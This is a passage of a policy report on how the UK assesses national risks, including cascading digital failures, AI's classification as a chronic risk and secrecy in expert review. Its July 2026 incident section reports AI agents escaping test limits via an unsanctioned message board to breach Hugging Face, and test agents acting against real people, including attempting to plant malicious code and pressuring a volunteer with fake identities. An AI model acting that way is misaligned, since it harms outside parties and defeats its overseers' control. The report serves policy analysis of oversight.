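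In May 2026 two UN agencies warned that digital risks were "largely underestimated", as reported in The Star's *UN warns of cascading failures in ‘digital pandemic’ scenario* (2026). One of them, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), set out priorities in *When digital systems fail*, including treating unintended digital disruption as a core risk, mapping dependencies between sectors and modelling chain reactions. The UK register now does the first of these.

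Work on the other methods is less advanced:

- **Dependency maps:** in July 2025 the Cabinet Office was still testing its Risk and Insight Navigator. An Energy Resilience Strategy, due in 2026, should address how other critical sectors depend on energy.
- **Stress tests:** in December 2025 the Cabinet Office piloted independent reviews of how well prepared the government is for crises that affect the whole system. A large exercise in 2027 will test its response to hybrid attacks, which might combine cyber attacks with sabotage of cables or pipelines.
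- **Combined scenarios:** UKHSA made "combined events" one of the seven themes in its health security assessment. The review of the NSRA's method is also considering multiple scenarios.

The review may improve the pandemic entry without doing much about cascades, because several versions of one risk would not by themselves show how different risks combine. The Lords committee wanted cascading scenarios based on infrastructure models. The published reforms do not yet amount to that, though the classified assessment may contain more.

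### AI as a cause of worse cyber attacks

In the 2026 register, officials treat AI mainly as something that worsens other risks, above all cyber attacks. According to the guide, AI can automate attacks, speed them up and let less skilled people carry them out. The Cabinet Office's press release for the new edition, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, links the three new cyber entries to AI's rapid spread and growing sophistication. Departments must also show how chronic risks, including AI, could worsen the emergencies they are responsible for.

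There is a good practical case for keeping AI inside the existing entries, because this leaves each emergency with the department that understands it. A water company that loses control of its pumps needs manual controls, spare equipment and tankers, whether or not the attacker used AI. A separate entry for "AI-assisted attack on water" would mostly repeat the cyber entry, and planners might count the same danger twice.

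Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports figures for the first five months of 2026 from Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre. He expects hackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale. The figure shows that capable attackers are already active, but not how many of the attacks used AI.

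The main weakness of this approach is that it adjusts one risk at a time and usually treats AI as a tool for attackers. It gives much less attention to what happens when an AI system is part of an essential service.

### One model in many services

If many organisations use the same AI model, they can all lose it at once. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 2% chance of losing its booking system during a winter. If the systems are independent, about two hospitals would lose theirs, with about a 1 in 30,000 chance of ten or more doing so. If all 100 systems depend completely on one model with the same 2% chance of failure, every hospital has a 1 in 50 chance of losing its booking system at the same time as all the others. Each hospital would record the same 2% risk in both cases, so only someone looking at all of them would notice the difference.

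Shared suppliers have caused failures like this many times. Besides the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages, RUSI cites an attack on one software supplier, Marquis, that affected more than 70 US banks and credit unions. These cases involved ordinary software, and the lesson extends to AI only if essential services come to rely on a few models as heavily as they rely on a few cloud companies. Sharing a supplier also has advantages, because a large one may fail less often and can repair every customer's system with one fix.

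The entry for digital resilience failure could cover a model that goes offline. It fits less well if the model keeps running and gives the same wrong answers everywhere. After a faulty update, for example, a model used by many hospitals might underestimate how urgently some patients need treatment. Each hospital would see only a few odd cases, and nothing would trigger an alert. The evidence that this could happen is mostly an argument from how shared software works, but that argument is strong enough to justify a stress test.

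### One advance that raises several risks

A better AI system for finding software flaws could help attackers target data centres, water companies and the police in the same month. Scoring each risk separately leaves out this connection. If three kinds of attack each have a 10% chance of happening within two years, and they are independent, the chance of all three happening in that time is 0.1%.

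Now suppose there is an even chance of a major AI advance, and that each attack has a 19% chance with it and a 1% chance without it. Each attack still has a 10% chance on average, so none of the scores changes, but the chance of all three rises to about 0.34%. That is more than three times as high as before, and enough to move the combination up a likelihood band. All three victims would probably need help from the same small group of cyber specialists.

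Attackers have been observed using AI, but the claim that one advance in AI would sharply raise several national risks together is still an inference. The inference is fairly safe where different sectors run the same old software, but weaker where their equipment differs or where defenders get the new AI system first and repair the flaws.

Officials could account for AI's effect on several cyber risks without adding an entry to the register. Every department responsible for a cyber risk could use one shared, dated estimate of what AI attackers can do. When AISI revised the estimate, departments would review all the affected scores together, and the Cabinet Office could see how many emergencies had become more likely at once.

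### Automated systems that react to one another

Automatic equipment can cause a collapse even when every part works as its owner intended. The generators in Spain and Portugal disconnected automatically to avoid damage, and together the disconnections brought down the grid. Something similar happened in US financial markets on 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another's orders.

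AI agents could create loops of this kind in more places. If several supermarkets used agents to manage stock, a small delay at a port might lead one agent to order extra food. The others could read the larger order as a sign of shortage and order more themselves, until they had emptied the warehouses. Security agents at different companies might similarly cut connections with each other, each treating the sudden loss of contact as evidence of an attack.

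The feedback is well established in power grids and markets, but a national emergency that begins with AI agents in food supply or cyber defence is still hypothetical. The Government Office for Science included failures that spread between agents in its Open Frontier scenario. Planners can use that scenario, but it is not evidence that such failures will happen. Operators can also limit the danger. Stock exchanges pause trading after sharp falls, and a supermarket could require a person to approve any order far above the usual size.

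Testing each agent alone would not reveal a loop that appears only when several interact. Companies would have to test their systems together, including with competitors' systems, and somebody would need the authority to organise the tests. Under the present arrangement, the food department would be responsible for the supermarkets and another department for the cyber defences, so there might be no department responsible for a loop that ran between them.

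## Slow-building risks and the classification of AI as chronic

Floods, power cuts and cyber attacks start at a particular time and eventually end, but other serious dangers build up over decades. For example, ordinary infections become harder to treat as microbes evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them, but ministers may never have to hold an emergency meeting about it.

### How slow risks make emergencies worse

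Both inquiries thought the government had neglected slow-building risks. The House of Lords committee found that the NSRA did not account for them and wanted a separate assessment looking 15 years ahead. Hallett, who chaired the Covid-19 inquiry, found that poor health and inequality had made the population more vulnerable before the virus arrived.

The government has since accepted the point about inequality. In his foreword to the Chronic Risks Analysis, the Cabinet Office minister Pat McFadden wrote that underinvestment in public services and a long failure to address inequality had "undoubtedly" worsened the impact of Covid-19. His party had been in office for only a year, so this was mostly a criticism of earlier governments.

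A slow-building risk can worsen a sudden one. Suppose a hypothetical new disease kills 3% of infected people who already have a long-term illness and 0.5% of everyone else. If 20% of the population has a long-term illness, a million infections spread evenly across the population cause 10,000 deaths. If that share has risen to 30%, the same number of infections causes 12,500. The extra 2,500 deaths come from the rise in long-term illness, which planners would miss if they studied only the new disease.

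The NSRA's scores are poorly suited to slow-building risks. A likelihood score gives the chance that an event will happen within two or five years, but climate change and poor health are already happening. They also have no start date from which to count deaths or costs.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis

In 2023 the government left chronic risks out of the public register. The Cabinet Office said this made the register more usable for emergency planners, and that chronic risks needed a separate process. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* called it a shame that the government had not updated these risks, given how serious they were. The replacement took almost two years. *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (McFadden, 2025) announced it in July 2025, along with an update on the government's response to Hallett's Module 1 report.

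The Chronic Risks Analysis groups 26 risks under seven themes.

| Theme | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 3 | Terrorism, organised crime |
| Technology and cyber security | 5 | AI, dominance of global technology companies |
| Geopolitical | 2 | State threats |
| Environmental | 4 | Climate change, biodiversity loss |
| Societal | 3 | Demographic change, disinformation |
| Biosecurity | 6 | Antimicrobial resistance, engineering biology |
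| Economic | 3 | Global supply chains, skills shortages |

Only 25 of the listed risks have an entry, because the government was still reviewing the effects of end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. The list has no separate risk for the general health of the population, despite Hallett's finding. The closest risks are demographic change and the disproportionate impact of risks on vulnerable people.

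The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science devised a new method because they thought probability-based assessments worked less well for systemic and enduring risks. For each risk, they reviewed the published evidence and had experts from government and universities challenge it. They then explored how the risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or holding workshops where none existed. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

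The analysis also includes an exercise for organisations. Staff pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios in which the risks combine. They choose the most challenging scenario, trace its effects from one year ahead to 20 years or more, and agree on their three most important responses. The worked example combines AI with cyber threats and skills shortages. In this scenario, AI-designed ransomware (software that locks an organisation's files until it pays) makes attacks more frequent and severe, and companies cannot recruit enough specialists to defend themselves.

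The results differ from the NRR in ways that affect what departments have to do.

| | National Risk Register | Chronic Risks Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | One reasonable worst case for each risk or variant | Several possible developments, near-term and longer-term |
| Scores | Likelihood and impact | None |
| Ownership | A lead government department | The AI entry names none |
| Action | The lead department must plan for the risk and lead the response | Examples of mitigations, which may not be current policy |
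| Updates | Rolling assessment, with public editions recently about 18 months apart | A snapshot, with a new edition planned before the end of this Parliament |

Leaving out the scores avoids giving falsely precise answers to questions such as how much harm disinformation will do by 2040. But it also makes it harder for ministers to compare chronic risks with one another, or with floods and cyber attacks, when they divide a budget. The lack of a named owner is more serious. If a flood plan fails, Parliament knows which secretary of state to question. The AI entry covers employment, crime, health care and national security, and a different minister could reasonably deny responsibility for each part.

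### What the AI entry covers

The four-page entry on AI concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks. It attributes their rapid progress to advances in machine learning, greater computing power and access to vast sets of training data. Its most prominent figure, from a 2023 government review, is that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, which would mean growth of 8 to 16 times a year. This measures what developers put into their models, so it gives little idea of how much harm the models might do.

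Some of the harms come from the data developers use. Biased data can lead to unfair decisions, and attackers can insert harmful data to distort a model's results. Other harms come from misuse, including fraud, disinformation, child sexual abuse material and cyber attacks by people who previously lacked the skill. The entry also mentions privacy, copyright, energy consumption and unequal access to the technology between countries.

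The government suggests that frontier AI may lead businesses to combine AI with human work more than to replace people completely, though repetitive jobs in finance and insurance are especially exposed. If enough people lost their jobs, income tax receipts would fall. The government lists the extent of job losses as a longer-term uncertainty, along with a possible AI arms race that would make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse.

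The listed responses are AISI's testing and advice, an NHS laboratory that brought together health bodies, academics and technology companies, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in 2024 to work with universities, industry and the intelligence agencies. These may help to prevent or reduce harm, but the entry names nobody who would manage an emergency.

The entry does not include loss of control. Its closest statement is that rapid advances could outpace safety measures. A diagram links AI to five other chronic risks and two kinds of acute event, a cyber attack and a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. In both acute cases, people use AI to carry out the attack.

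Half of the entry's 14 footnotes cite work from 2023, so some of its evidence was already two years old on publication. The current Parliament can last until 2029, so the government could leave the entry unchanged for four years and still keep its promise of a new edition.

### AI in the public registers, 2023–2026

The August 2023 register was the first to feature AI, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). The register described AI's implications as "spanning chronic and acute", and gave harmful misinformation and reduced economic competitiveness as examples, but it had no entry for AI among the acute risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, pointed out this gap and suggested that AI could cause acute harm by making accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation worse.

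Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers did not know what to do about it. He wanted a subcommittee of the National Security Council to track the risk. Three years later, as Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, Jones presented the 2026 register to Parliament. In the Cabinet Office's announcement, he said AI offered huge opportunities for the economy and security, and also gave criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks.

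By then the government had mostly stopped describing AI as both chronic and acute. According to Jarvis, the 2025 register called AI a chronic risk. The government's 2026 guide gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The government's progress report from the same month discusses AI under longer-term challenges and covers concerns about jobs, the economy, cyber attacks and the effect of convincing fake videos on public trust.

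### The science department's AI Risk Register

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next NRR would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis replied on 25 February that they were in the AI Risk Register of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which covers AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. He did not commit to adding them to the NRR, and none of the new entries the government announced in July is for loss of control.

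The Central AI Risk Function maintains the AI Risk Register. The department set up the unit in autumn 2023, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. Lord Vallance, a minister and former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told Parliament in February 2025 that it brought together policymakers and AI experts to continuously identify, assess and prepare for AI risks.

The government does not appear to have published the register. When an MP asked in 2024 how many risks it contained, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) gave no number but said that publication would begin "from Spring 2024". A general election followed that July. Jarvis's answer in 2026 did not mention publication.

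Outsiders therefore cannot tell how severe the loss-of-control scenarios are, how likely officials think they are, or whether any department has written a plan for them. It is also less clear who owns the AI Risk Register, which may have moved to a new department. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a September letter from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gives his departments as the Cabinet Office and a "Department for Business, Innovation Science and Trade".

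Mohamed's question was one of several about AI risks that month, including one about the mechanisms for coordinating preparedness across government for a loss of control over AI. Narayan answered that question on 5 March by describing AISI's research on whether models could evade human control, and a fund of up to £27 million for research into making AI systems behave as people intend. He added that the government would legislate where the evidence showed serious gaps. He did not name a response plan or a body that would coordinate one.

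### Carrying chronic risks into acute assessments

To connect the two assessments, the UK government's 2026 guide requires each risk owner, at every update of the NSRA and the NRR, to provide evidence of how chronic risks "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate acute events".

For flooding, Defra could begin with the Environment Agency's estimates that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk and that climate change could raise this to 8 million by 2050. It could then ask whether skills shortages would leave too few engineers to repair pumps and barriers. The task is manageable because there are only 25 chronic entries to check, and most will have little to do with a particular flood. The rule partly meets the part of Hallett's Recommendation 3 on long-term risks.

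The rule suits AI-assisted crime well, because each kind of cyber attack already has a risk owner who can judge how AI might make it worse. It is much less useful for loss of control, because a chronic risk enters the acute assessment only through an emergency that already has an entry. No owner therefore has to ask whether AI could cause a new kind of emergency. The guide also refers owners to the Chronic Risks Analysis for descriptions of chronic risks, but the AI entry there leaves out loss of control, so an official could follow the rule carefully and never consider that risk.

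### Two incidents in July 2026

Two events soon tested the government's decision to treat AI as a chronic risk. In the first, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee letter, the agents escaped the limits of the test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the agents gained access to Hugging Face's production database, which supports its live services. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

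The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents, which were under test, had probably carried it out. The public therefore knew about the attack for four days without knowing its likely cause.

The second incident happened at AISI, during a cyber security test between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents from seven models tried to solve a security challenge. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused.

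AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the AI companies' safeguards against cyber misuse, conditions that do not apply to the versions the public can use. Some of the instructions were also faulty and led the agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within its limits. But some agents behaved this way even when they had the information they needed. AISI could not establish when the agents understood they were acting in the real world.

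Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused instructions it had left behind, so the nine runs should not be read as a 21% chance of such behaviour elsewhere. This is also AISI's account of its own failure, though AISI has been open about its mistakes and plans an independent review by METR.

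### The case for an acute entry

Both incidents fit the government's definition of an acute risk. Each lasted a few days. At AISI, staff mounted a small-scale emergency response, stopping the tests and isolating the machines within an hour of the alert.

The government also covers several other subjects in both assessments. It classes changes in terrorism as a chronic risk and a terrorist attack as an acute one. Climate change is a chronic risk, but heatwaves and floods have their own entries in the NRR. Animal diseases appear in the Chronic Risks Analysis, and an outbreak of African swine fever is an acute risk with its own score. Classifying AI as a chronic risk is therefore no reason to leave sudden events that AI might cause out of the acute assessment.

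Loss of control over AI could be a chronic or an acute risk. The House of Lords Library distinguishes a passive kind, in which people stop properly overseeing AI systems because they trust them too much or because competition pushes them to automate, from an active kind, in which the systems undermine human control. The passive kind could develop over years without an obvious emergency, while the active kind could begin suddenly.

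When the government published the Chronic Risks Analysis in July 2025, the case for treating active loss of control as a future problem was well supported. Experts agreed that AI systems could not yet undermine human control, and the head of MI5, the domestic security service, was still calling it a potential future risk that October. The incidents of July 2026 weaken that case because they showed that agents could take harmful actions against outsiders without anyone telling them to, although they did not show that AI systems could escape control for long.

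### The case for the present arrangement

The incidents did little harm, which is the strongest evidence on the other side. The AISI incident would probably not reach even the lowest level of the NSRA's impact scale, which starts at one death or losses in the millions of pounds. The breach of Hugging Face was more serious, but it did not create a national emergency for UK responders. Under the older rules, officials set aside risks that would not stretch central government.

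The causes are also ongoing. AISI blamed persistent agents, difficult or faulty tasks, open internet access and monitoring not designed to catch this behaviour as it happened. The remedies are better tests and tighter controls, which AISI can introduce without an emergency plan. Later in the year, AISI was still concerned about a trend. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports a letter in which AISI told the prime minister that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it was highly uncertain about this.

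Existing entries may also be enough when an emergency comes. In November 2026 a cyber attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline. According to Lynch and Corbett, in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. He added that the government had prepared for such a scenario, and payments continued. Officials did not need an AI entry because their plans for a cyber attack still applied.

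That example is less helpful for loss of control, where there may be no attacker. The argument from limited harm also has a weakness, because an NRR entry describes the worst plausible version of a risk, and near misses do little damage. AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. But a department cannot assume that a more capable agent would cause a national emergency. It would have to explain how the damage could spread from one company or software project to hospitals, banks or power supplies, which did not happen in either incident.

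The continuing causes do not count against an acute entry either, since floods also have continuing causes and the government still plans for the day a river overflows. On balance, the July incidents justify assessing an acute scenario for loss of control, but they help much less in judging how likely or severe it would be.

### What a separate entry would change

The first practical change would be to appoint a lead government department. Currently, AISI tests the models, the Central AI Risk Function keeps a register, the National Cyber Security Centre deals with attacks, and the AI minister works across two departments. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the prime minister, which might settle disputes among these bodies and the minister. One secretary of state would still have to be accountable for the plan.

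That department would have to choose a reasonable worst-case scenario for loss of control and score it, and a panel of outside experts would challenge the result. Local resilience forums would see the assessment through the NSRA and could check whether their plans for lost services would still work. If the impact score were high enough, the scenario could become a priority for a national exercise.

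The Hugging Face breach suggests what such a plan would need to cover. A similar attack could hit a British data centre and, as in July, nobody might know for several days that the attacker was an AI agent being tested. To prepare for this, the lead department would need to decide who asks the main AI companies whether the agents are theirs, how quickly the companies should reply, and what to do if none of them recognises the activity. AISI could stop its own agents within an hour because it controlled the machines, but it could not do that to a system running on a foreign company's servers.

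An entry would not create the powers needed to carry out such a plan or oblige AI companies to report incidents, a requirement ministers were only considering in October 2026. It would take up officials' and experts' time and overlap with the cyber entries on questions such as how to restore a hospital's records. The department might also model its scenario too closely on the July incidents because they are the best documented.

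A quicker option is to add a variant to an existing cyber risk, as officials have done with the three types of flooding. The variant could use the same plans for restoring services and add steps specific to an AI agent that nobody is directing, such as contacting its developer and finding other copies. But it would cover only the kinds of loss of control that look like a cyber attack. Officials would still have to add the passive kind to the AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis.

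## Secrecy, expert challenge and who holds the evidence

Officials can correct a mistake in the assessment only if somebody notices it. Suppose one reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting a particular error. If five reviewers work independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one will find it (1 − 0.7⁵). If all five share the same training and assumptions, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance falls towards 30%. If the evidence that would expose the error is in a company's private records, adding reviewers who cannot see those records makes no difference.

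The two inquiries found that the UK's system had too few outside reviewers and too much agreement among insiders. For AI, the bigger problem may be that the evidence is in company records.

### A culture of secrecy

The House of Lords committee found that officials produced the NSRA largely in private. Nine expert groups checked some of the risks that affected several departments, but outsiders could not easily find out who was in these groups. Roger Hargreaves, whose unit ran the assessment, told the committee that adding independent challenge was "probably our highest priority for the next round".

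Ian Lisk chaired the Natural Hazards Partnership, a group of public bodies invited to scrutinise parts of the national risk assessment. He said that some of these bodies could not review the process from beginning to end because they lacked the security clearance to read the more classified material.

The 2010 eruption of Iceland's Eyjafjallajökull volcano shows what a small circle can miss. Ash closed 300 airports in 12 European countries and cost airlines $1.7 billion. Neither the 2008 register nor the edition published a month before the eruption mentioned volcanoes. Sir John Beddington, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the committee that nobody had thought about the risk from Iceland, although its volcanoes erupt often. An outside geologist who read a draft might well have raised it. But publication alone was not enough, because the 2008 register was public and the next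 edition still omitted volcanoes.

Secrecy also kept information from people who would have to respond. Fiona Twycross, a witness on local resilience, said the government often asked local forums to plan without giving them the information it had. John Barradell, another local witness, wanted departments to have a legal duty to share it. Local planners wanted to know what central government was already doing about each risk, so they could work on the rest.

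Businesses knew even less. Leigh Pomlett, who spoke for the supply chain industry, had not known the risk register existed. Adam Marshall, a former head of the British Chambers of Commerce, could not recall central government ever inviting him to discuss risk.

The committee read the Official-Sensitive version of the NSRA and concluded that much of it did not need to be secret. It recommended publishing the contents except where doing so would pose a direct risk to national security. It also wanted the government to share all its emergency planning documents with local resilience forums, with the same exception, and to meet trade associations at least twice a year.

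### Agreement among the experts

Many witnesses at the Covid Inquiry, including David Cameron, Jeremy Hunt and Sir Christopher Whitty, blamed "groupthink", in which members of a group come to think about the same things in the same way. Two witnesses, including Dame Jenny Harries, the head of the UK Health Security Agency, rejected this explanation. It is convenient for former ministers because it spreads the blame. Hallett accepted that groupthink had played a part, but she wanted to know what had caused it, and she mainly blamed the leaders of the responsible organisations.

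One cause was outside praise. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' readiness for disease, ranked the UK second in the world. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that the index proved a very poor guide to how countries would cope with a real pandemic.

Another cause was the way the government used its advisers. The New and Emerging Respiratory Virus Threats Advisory Group mostly answered questions from the health department. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the group, said these questions filled its agendas and left no time for the unexpected, including viruses other than influenza. She had assumed that other committees were discussing the rest. The chair of the government's vaccine committee said that, as far as he knew, the department had never asked the committee to plan for any pandemic except influenza.

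Between emergencies, nobody coordinated these committees or checked for gaps. Their advice was mostly biomedical, with no comparable advice on the economy or society. Some experts hardly knew whether the government had acted on their advice.

The advisers disagreed about whether they should go beyond the government's questions. Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, a former chair of the respiratory virus group, thought a committee should keep to the questions it received. Whitty suggested that advisers spend about 80% of their time on the government's questions and 20% on matters it had not raised. Hallett preferred Whitty's approach. It leaves time for questions nobody in government has thought to ask, and still meets Van-Tam's concern that ministers get the answers they need.

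Hallett also wanted ministers to question advice more, even when they lack expert knowledge. During a 2016 pandemic exercise, officials asked Hunt, then health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives. He refused, and officials then wrote new rules for making such decisions. Hallett thought ministers should routinely say "tell me about the debate" to their advisers, instead of asking only for an agreed view.

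### Red teams and an independent body

A red team is a group that challenges a plan's assumptions, looks for ways it could fail and suggests alternatives. Hallett recommended including both subject experts and people who know little about the subject but are good at analysing arguments. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* say that the teams should come from outside government and the civil service.

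The Ministry of Defence had already published guidance on red teams in 2010. Expert groups with some of the same features, which some of the documents called "challenge groups", helped to develop the national assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019. All three assessments still assumed that only influenza could cause a large pandemic. Hallett heard that one of the groups, made up of behavioural scientists, had little say in what it examined, and outside reviewers are of limited use if officials choose all the questions.

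Both inquiries wanted a permanent independent body. The Lords committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a Government Chief Risk Officer, which would set standards and audit departments against them. Sir Oliver Letwin had told the committee that a minister for resilience would not be enough, because no such minister would ever be senior enough to make the prime minister and the chancellor spend more on something that was not yet happening.

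Hallett wanted a body established by law to advise the UK's four governments, assess how well prepared they were, and recommend what they would need. It was supposed to start work by July 2025, before Parliament passed the legislation.

### What the government has done

The table compares the main proposals with the position in the UK Government's progress report of July 2026.

| Proposal | Position in July 2026 | What is missing |
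|---|---|---|
| Publish most of the NSRA | A public register with 95 entries | The NSRA itself, and some sensitive risks |
| Red teams from outside government | A new government function red-teamed an internal assessment of response capability | Any stated role for outsiders |
| Independent statutory body | Independent panels, piloted in December 2025 | The full programme, and a basis in law |
| Exercise reports within three months | Report on the national pandemic exercise due in winter 2026 | The report, which will be at least five months late |
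| Regular forum with business | UK Resilience Forum due to meet in autumn 2026 | The first meeting |

The government has gone furthest on publication. The public register has more than doubled in size since 2020, and the government describes its approach as "transparent by default". But the 2025 edition averaged the scores of grouped sensitive risks, which still hides some detail. A group with one risk scoring 2 for impact and another scoring 5 would appear at 3.5, so a reader could not tell that one of them was catastrophic.

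The expert panels that review NSRA entries now have independent chairs, which is an improvement on the arrangement Hargreaves described. The progress report does not explain who appoints the chairs or what happens if a department rejects a panel's criticism. If the department can overrule the panel in private, much of the benefit is lost.

The panels piloted in December 2025 will instead use experts from outside government to examine the government's plans for the most serious emergencies and recommend improvements. This covers part of what Hallett wanted from a statutory body. But the Cabinet Office developed the programme, could end it without asking Parliament, and leads the system the panels will examine.

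The red-teaming exercise, supported by the Government Office for Science, covered all 23 response capabilities in the National Capabilities Assessment, which measures how ready the government is for its worst-case scenarios. This is a serious test of whether the country could respond, but a team that takes those scenarios as given would not find out if one of them was wrong.

### Reasons for keeping some material secret

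Attackers could use a detailed assessment of an attack on the water supply to choose their targets. Companies may also tell the government less about their weaknesses if they expect the information to be published. David Blagden, a security researcher who gave evidence to the Lords committee, accepted the need for some secrecy about malicious risks. He thought secrecy about floods and other accidents mainly prevented outsiders from questioning the assumptions behind the assessments.

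Local responders often don't need the sensitive part of a threat analysis. A hospital preparing for a cyber attack needs to know which systems might fail and for how long, but not which software flaw the attacker would use. The Lords committee recommended that when the government withholds an analysis of a threat, it should still give local forums enough information to prepare for the consequences.

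AI does not fit neatly into Blagden's division. Loss of control would not be a deliberate attack, which is a reason to be open about it. But a detailed account of how an AI agent escaped its restrictions could help someone cause another escape on purpose. The government could publish the scenario, its likely consequences and the department responsible, but leave out the method. It does not appear to have done so for the loss-of-control scenarios in the AI Risk Register.

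### Evidence that AI developers hold

The facts needed to correct the pandemic scenario, such as those about SARS and MERS, were public before Covid-19, and a good red team could have asked why the UK was preparing for only one kind of pandemic. But much of the decisive evidence about advanced AI is held by private companies, most of them abroad. They know how a model behaved in training, what it does when their own staff use it, and which incidents they have investigated.

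AISI sees some of this evidence by working with the developers. Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI's testing had found many weaknesses, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed before releasing the models. AISI can also test models in ways the public cannot. In July 2026, for example, it ran models without the companies' safeguards against cyber misuse.

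AISI can test a model without knowing what it has done elsewhere. An MP asked Narayan how AISI systematically received information about incidents involving autonomous systems in critical national infrastructure. He replied that close collaboration with industry enabled information-sharing, but did not name a formal reporting channel, a deadline or a legal power to demand records.

Because this cooperation is voluntary, companies may let AISI test a model earlier, and discuss problems more frankly, than they would with a regulator that could fine them. But AISI also has a reason to avoid upsetting them, because they can stop sharing information. If a month passes with no reported problems, ministers cannot easily tell whether there were none or whether nobody reported them.

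Leading developers also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model, what they found and what safeguards they added. These can be long and frank, and sometimes include results from outside testers. But the company decides what to include, and readers usually cannot check its account against the original records. A system card describes a model around the time of its release, so it cannot cover an incident months later.

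In October 2026, AI developers in the UK had no general duty to report serious incidents, though ministers were considering one. Data protection law does require organisations to report some personal data breaches to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. In an attack on a hospital, that duty would normally fall on the hospital, but the hospital may not have noticed the intrusion, and the AI developer might be the only organisation that knows about it.

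### The Medicare delay

An incident involving OpenAI and Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows that a government may learn of a problem months after it happens. The access to Medicare took place in June 2026, OpenAI discovered it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September.

On these dates, OpenAI took between one and three months to discover the access, depending on the exact days. Another 10 to 40 days passed before the government knew. In total, the government was unaware of the access for more than ten weeks.

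A rule requiring companies to report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them would have reduced the second delay to three days. Only better monitoring by OpenAI or Medicare could have shortened the first. If the deadline is very short, early reports will sometimes be wrong, because investigators may need several days to work out what happened. A company could send a brief warning first and the details later.

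This was one case in another country, so it does not show how long such delays usually last. In the Medicare case, the company knew before the government did, whereas the public knew about the Hugging Face breach before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

### Whether outside challenge can fill the gap

Suppose something like the Medicare incident had happened in Britain, and a panel had met on 1 September to review the likelihood of an AI agent breaking into a public service. Even if its members had been independent, well qualified and willing to argue, they would have approved or changed the score without knowing that such a break-in had already happened.

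A red team could have found a different error, the assumption that officials would know about any serious incident. If the department had counted four incidents in a year, the team could have asked what share of incidents companies report. The true number would be about eight if companies report half of them, and about 40 if they report one in ten. The team could not have said which figure was right, but it could have stopped the department from treating four as the total.

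Developers' staff would bring more knowledge to the panels, but they would also have a financial interest in the result, and confidentiality agreements might prevent them from discussing the most important evidence. AISI's staff have less of a conflict of interest and could brief a panel in private, but they can pass on only what the companies have shown them.

An independent statutory body would not solve this by itself. Both inquiries proposed bodies to examine how well the government had prepared, and neither proposal includes a power to demand records from private companies. Parliament could add that power, but it would be hard to enforce against a developer with no staff or computers in the UK.

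Until someone in government can see the records, a panel can give the score a low confidence rating and list the evidence it could not obtain and the company that holds it. Ministers would then know what to ask each company and whether it had refused to answer.

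## From assessment to the ability to act

An accurate assessment protects people only when officials use it to buy equipment, train staff or change the law. By the end of 2016 the UK had rated pandemics among its most serious risks, written a detailed scenario and held a national exercise. The exercise exposed serious weaknesses, most of which remained when Covid-19 arrived.

### What should follow a score

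The Cabinet Office turns the scenarios in the NSRA into National Resilience Planning Assumptions, which set out how severe an emergency responders should be ready for. For example, if three different emergencies would leave 10,000, 25,000 and 40,000 people in need of shelter for a week, planners can prepare for 40,000 and use the same beds after a flood, a fire or an explosion.

Officials then compare that figure with the country's existing response capability. If councils can shelter 28,000 people, they are 12,000 places short, and somebody has to pay for more places or accept the gap. If councils get the money, they need to test the expanded capacity in an exercise, because a list of beds does not show every problem. For example, if a quarter of the staff live in the flooded area, councils might open only 30,000 of their 40,000 places. They would then have to correct the plan and test it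 again.

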